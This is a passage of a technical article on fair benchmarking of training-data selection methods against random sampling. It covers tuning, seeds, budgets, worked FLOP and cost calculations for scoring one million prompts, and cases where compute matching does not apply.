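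The best settings depend on the data, so using identical settings for every method doesn't ensure a fair comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025; not the groups behind CAP and OPUS) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, but the deduplicated version did better when the rate was slightly higher.

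They explain the reversal with an approximation for one training step. With learning rate η, the change in validation loss is about

−η × a + (η²/2) × h

Here a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and h measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and h = 8, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and h = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. At η = 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.07 compared with 0.06 for A.

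Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare each dataset at its own best settings:

best dataset = the one with the lowest value of (minimum over settings of validation loss)

One proposal for saving tuning runs is to train small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, the rankings from a small model trained this way had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those from tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

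This shortcut can help a developer shortlist selectors at equal dataset size, but it doesn't suit a compute-matched test. At a very low learning rate, progress is roughly proportional to the number of updates, so the random baseline would benefit from its extra updates far more than in normal training. The first term is also the inner product that gradient-based selectors use as a score, which may give those selectors an advantage.

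For the final comparison, each method should get the same number of tuning trials at each budget, and the learning rate should be the first setting varied. Dahl and colleagues treat the tuning procedure as part of the method, so a selector tuned with 50 trials and the same selector tuned with five count as two different methods. They also warn about unrecorded tuning, such as the versions a research group tried and dropped before publication. The best protection is a final test on a pool and a task that were not used to develop the selector.

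### Running several budgets and several seeds

A method that wins at one budget can lose at another. Kaddour and colleagues tested layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. The table shows a T5 language model's scores on a set of instruction tasks.

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
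| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |

A study with only the 6-hour budget would have reported a gain of almost five points. Selection is likely to show the opposite pattern when scoring takes a large, fixed amount of compute time, because that time matters most at small budgets. Results should therefore be plotted as accuracy against total compute time, with the budget doubling from one point to the next. The selector's curve starts where scoring ends, since there is no trained model before then.

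Model size matters too. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the speedup from the fastest optimizers fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the scores vary between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s × √(2/n). Kaddour and colleagues' baseline had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on GLUE at 24 hours. With three seeds, the standard error is 0.9 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. About ten seeds would bring the standard error down to half a point. At 12 hours the standard deviation was only 0.2, so three seeds were plenty.

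A fair comparison should repeat the whole procedure with each seed, including the random draw for the baseline and any warm-up for the selector. Changing the seed only for the final training run hides variation in the selection, which was large for LESS when Yang and colleagues changed its warm-up data.

Researchers should also decide in advance which checkpoint to report. Picking the epoch with the highest test accuracy uses the test set for tuning. In Liu and Han's experiments, this raised scores by only about 0.1 points, but it changed which method scored highest at two of the Tiny ImageNet budgets.

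### Running the selector with free scoring

If data selection does worse than random sampling, the developer can help explain why by running another comparison that ignores the cost of scoring and gives both methods the same training budget.

| Scoring free | Scoring counted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Selector loses | Selector loses | The scores don't find better data, so cheaper scoring won't help |
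| Selector wins | Selector loses | The scores find better data but cost too much |
| Selector wins | Selector wins | Selection is worth its cost at this budget |

In the second case, a smaller scoring model or more reuse might make the selector worthwhile. The batch selectors that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and Herding in Liu and Han's study, are examples of the first case.

A selector that loses to random sampling even when the compute for scoring isn't counted may also have a programming error. Liu and Han found nine errors in DeepCore, a public library of selectors. One of them made Herding pick the image farthest from its target instead of the nearest. Fixing it raised the accuracy of a model trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 72.2%, a larger gain than most papers report for their selectors. A developer should first check that the code reproduces the selector's published results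 at equal dataset size.

### A worked example with one million prompts

Suppose a developer has one million prompts of 500 tokens each, including the answers. The plan is to keep 10% and train an 8-billion-parameter model on them for two epochs. By the 6N rule, training costs

6 × 8 billion × 100,000 × 500 × 2 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOPs

The first option is a 70-billion-parameter judge that reads every prompt and writes 50 tokens about it. It processes 550 million tokens at 140 billion FLOPs each, or 7.7 × 10^19 FLOPs in total, as much as 16 training runs. This assumes that the judge processes its instructions once and reuses the result. If it read 300 tokens of instructions with every prompt, scoring would take as much compute as 25 runs.

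The second option is a perplexity score from the 8-billion-parameter model itself. One forward pass over the pool takes 8 × 10^18 FLOPs, as much compute as 1.7 runs.

The third option follows FineWeb-Edu's approach. The judge rates a random 1% of the prompts, using 7.7 × 10^17 FLOPs. A 0.1-billion-parameter classifier trained on those ratings then scores the whole pool, using another 1 × 10^17. Training the classifier adds almost nothing, so the total is about 9 × 10^17 FLOPs, or 18% of a run's compute.

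The next table shows how large a random subset a baseline could train on with the same total compute if the scores are used for K training runs. The break-even formula gives the first column of percentages, and dividing the part added for scoring by K gives the others.

| Scoring method | Scoring cost in runs | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge on every prompt | 16 | 170% | 42% | 18% |
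| 8B perplexity | 1.7 | 27% | 13% | 11% |
| Judge on 1%, then classifier | 0.18 | 11.8% | 10.4% | 10.1% |

With one run, the judge's budget would cover 3.4 passes over the entire pool. Even with 20 runs, judge-selected data would have to beat almost twice as much random data. The perplexity budget would cover 267,000 random prompts used twice or 533,000 used once, and the developer should try both.

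The classifier only has to beat a random 11.8% sample, so a small gain in accuracy would justify it. Its weakness is that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 ratings it learns from are for prompts in the top tenth. The developer could check how well it imitates the judge by having the judge rate another 1,000 prompts, for 1.6% of a run.

Tuning could easily take more compute than the scoring. Suppose the developer tries three sets of rating instructions, each with new ratings, a new classifier and a trial training run, and keeps the best model. The two rejected versions add compute equal to 2.4 training runs. The matched random subset then rises from 11.8% to 35%, unless the developer also gives the baseline two extra tuning runs.

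The choice between measuring in FLOPs and measuring in hours matters most for the judge. Suppose an H100 processor reaches 40% of its maximum speed when it trains or reads text, but only 5% when it writes. A training run then takes 3.4 hours. The judge takes 49 hours to read the prompts and 39 to write about them, which equals 26 training runs by time but 16 by FLOPs. The two figures differ because writing accounts for 9% of the judge's FLOPs but 44% of its time.

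If the developer instead bought the judge's ratings through an API at $0.50 per million tokens, they would cost $275. A training run costs $8.40 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour, so the ratings would cost about as much as 33 runs.

### Which reuses count

K should be the number of models that the developer needs and would have trained anyway. Calling a cost reusable without giving a value for K in effect sets K to infinity.

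Repeated seeds, like the five in the MtS totals, and trial runs for choosing the learning rate don't count as reuses. Suppose the developer in the example makes ten trial runs on data selected by perplexity. Someone using random data could do the ten trials on 10% subsets and put all the compute saved by not scoring into the last run, which could then use 27% of the pool. Counting the trials as ten reuses would give the random baseline only 11.7% of the pool per run.

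A different model or task counts as reuse only if the same scores work for it, as LESS's stored gradients do for a new task. A subset that is good for one network may be poor for another, so the developer should measure the gain on each new model, or at least on a few.

Other people may reuse a developer's scores or classifier, but that doesn't reduce the developer's own scoring cost. A research group that releases either one should report one cost for the first user and another for later users. Both figures should include the cost of scoring any data added to the pool.

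### When compute matching is the wrong test

When human labor is the scarce resource, the scoring cost hardly affects the comparison. Suppose experts write answers for $5 each and the developer can afford 10,000. Scoring a million prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 5.6 H100-hours, or $14 at the rental price above. That would buy the baseline about three more answers, so comparing the methods at an equal number of labels gives practically the same result as comparing them at an equal total budget. Liu and Han's benchmark excludes active learning, in which a method chooses the examples for people to label, because it changes what the evaluation has to count.

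The comparison also changes once the random baseline has used every example in the pool, because a larger budget then only adds repeat passes. The developer should check whether selection beats the best model that any number of passes over the full pool can produce. In the example, the judge's budget already covers 3.4 passes. If accuracy peaks after two, the developer should compare the model trained on the judge's selection with the two-pass model and report the scoring cost separately.

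Compute matching also makes little sense when selection is meant to remove harmful content, as in *Deep Ignorance*, because adding more random data can't remove it. It would be better to compare ways of removing it, such as a keyword search alone and a keyword search followed by a classifier. The results should include how much harmful knowledge remains, how much general ability the model loses and how much compute each filter uses.

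Selection can also reduce the compute needed to run a model after training. If better data lets a 4-billion-parameter model match an 8-billion-parameter one, every token it processes takes 8 billion fewer FLOPs. This saving would offset the compute used by the 70-billion-parameter judge in the example after about 10 billion tokens, which a popular service could process quickly. A comparison that counts this saving should use a compute budget that covers scoring, training and expected use together. The baselines should include a 4-billion-parameter model trained for longer on random data, since extra training might close the gap without any selection.
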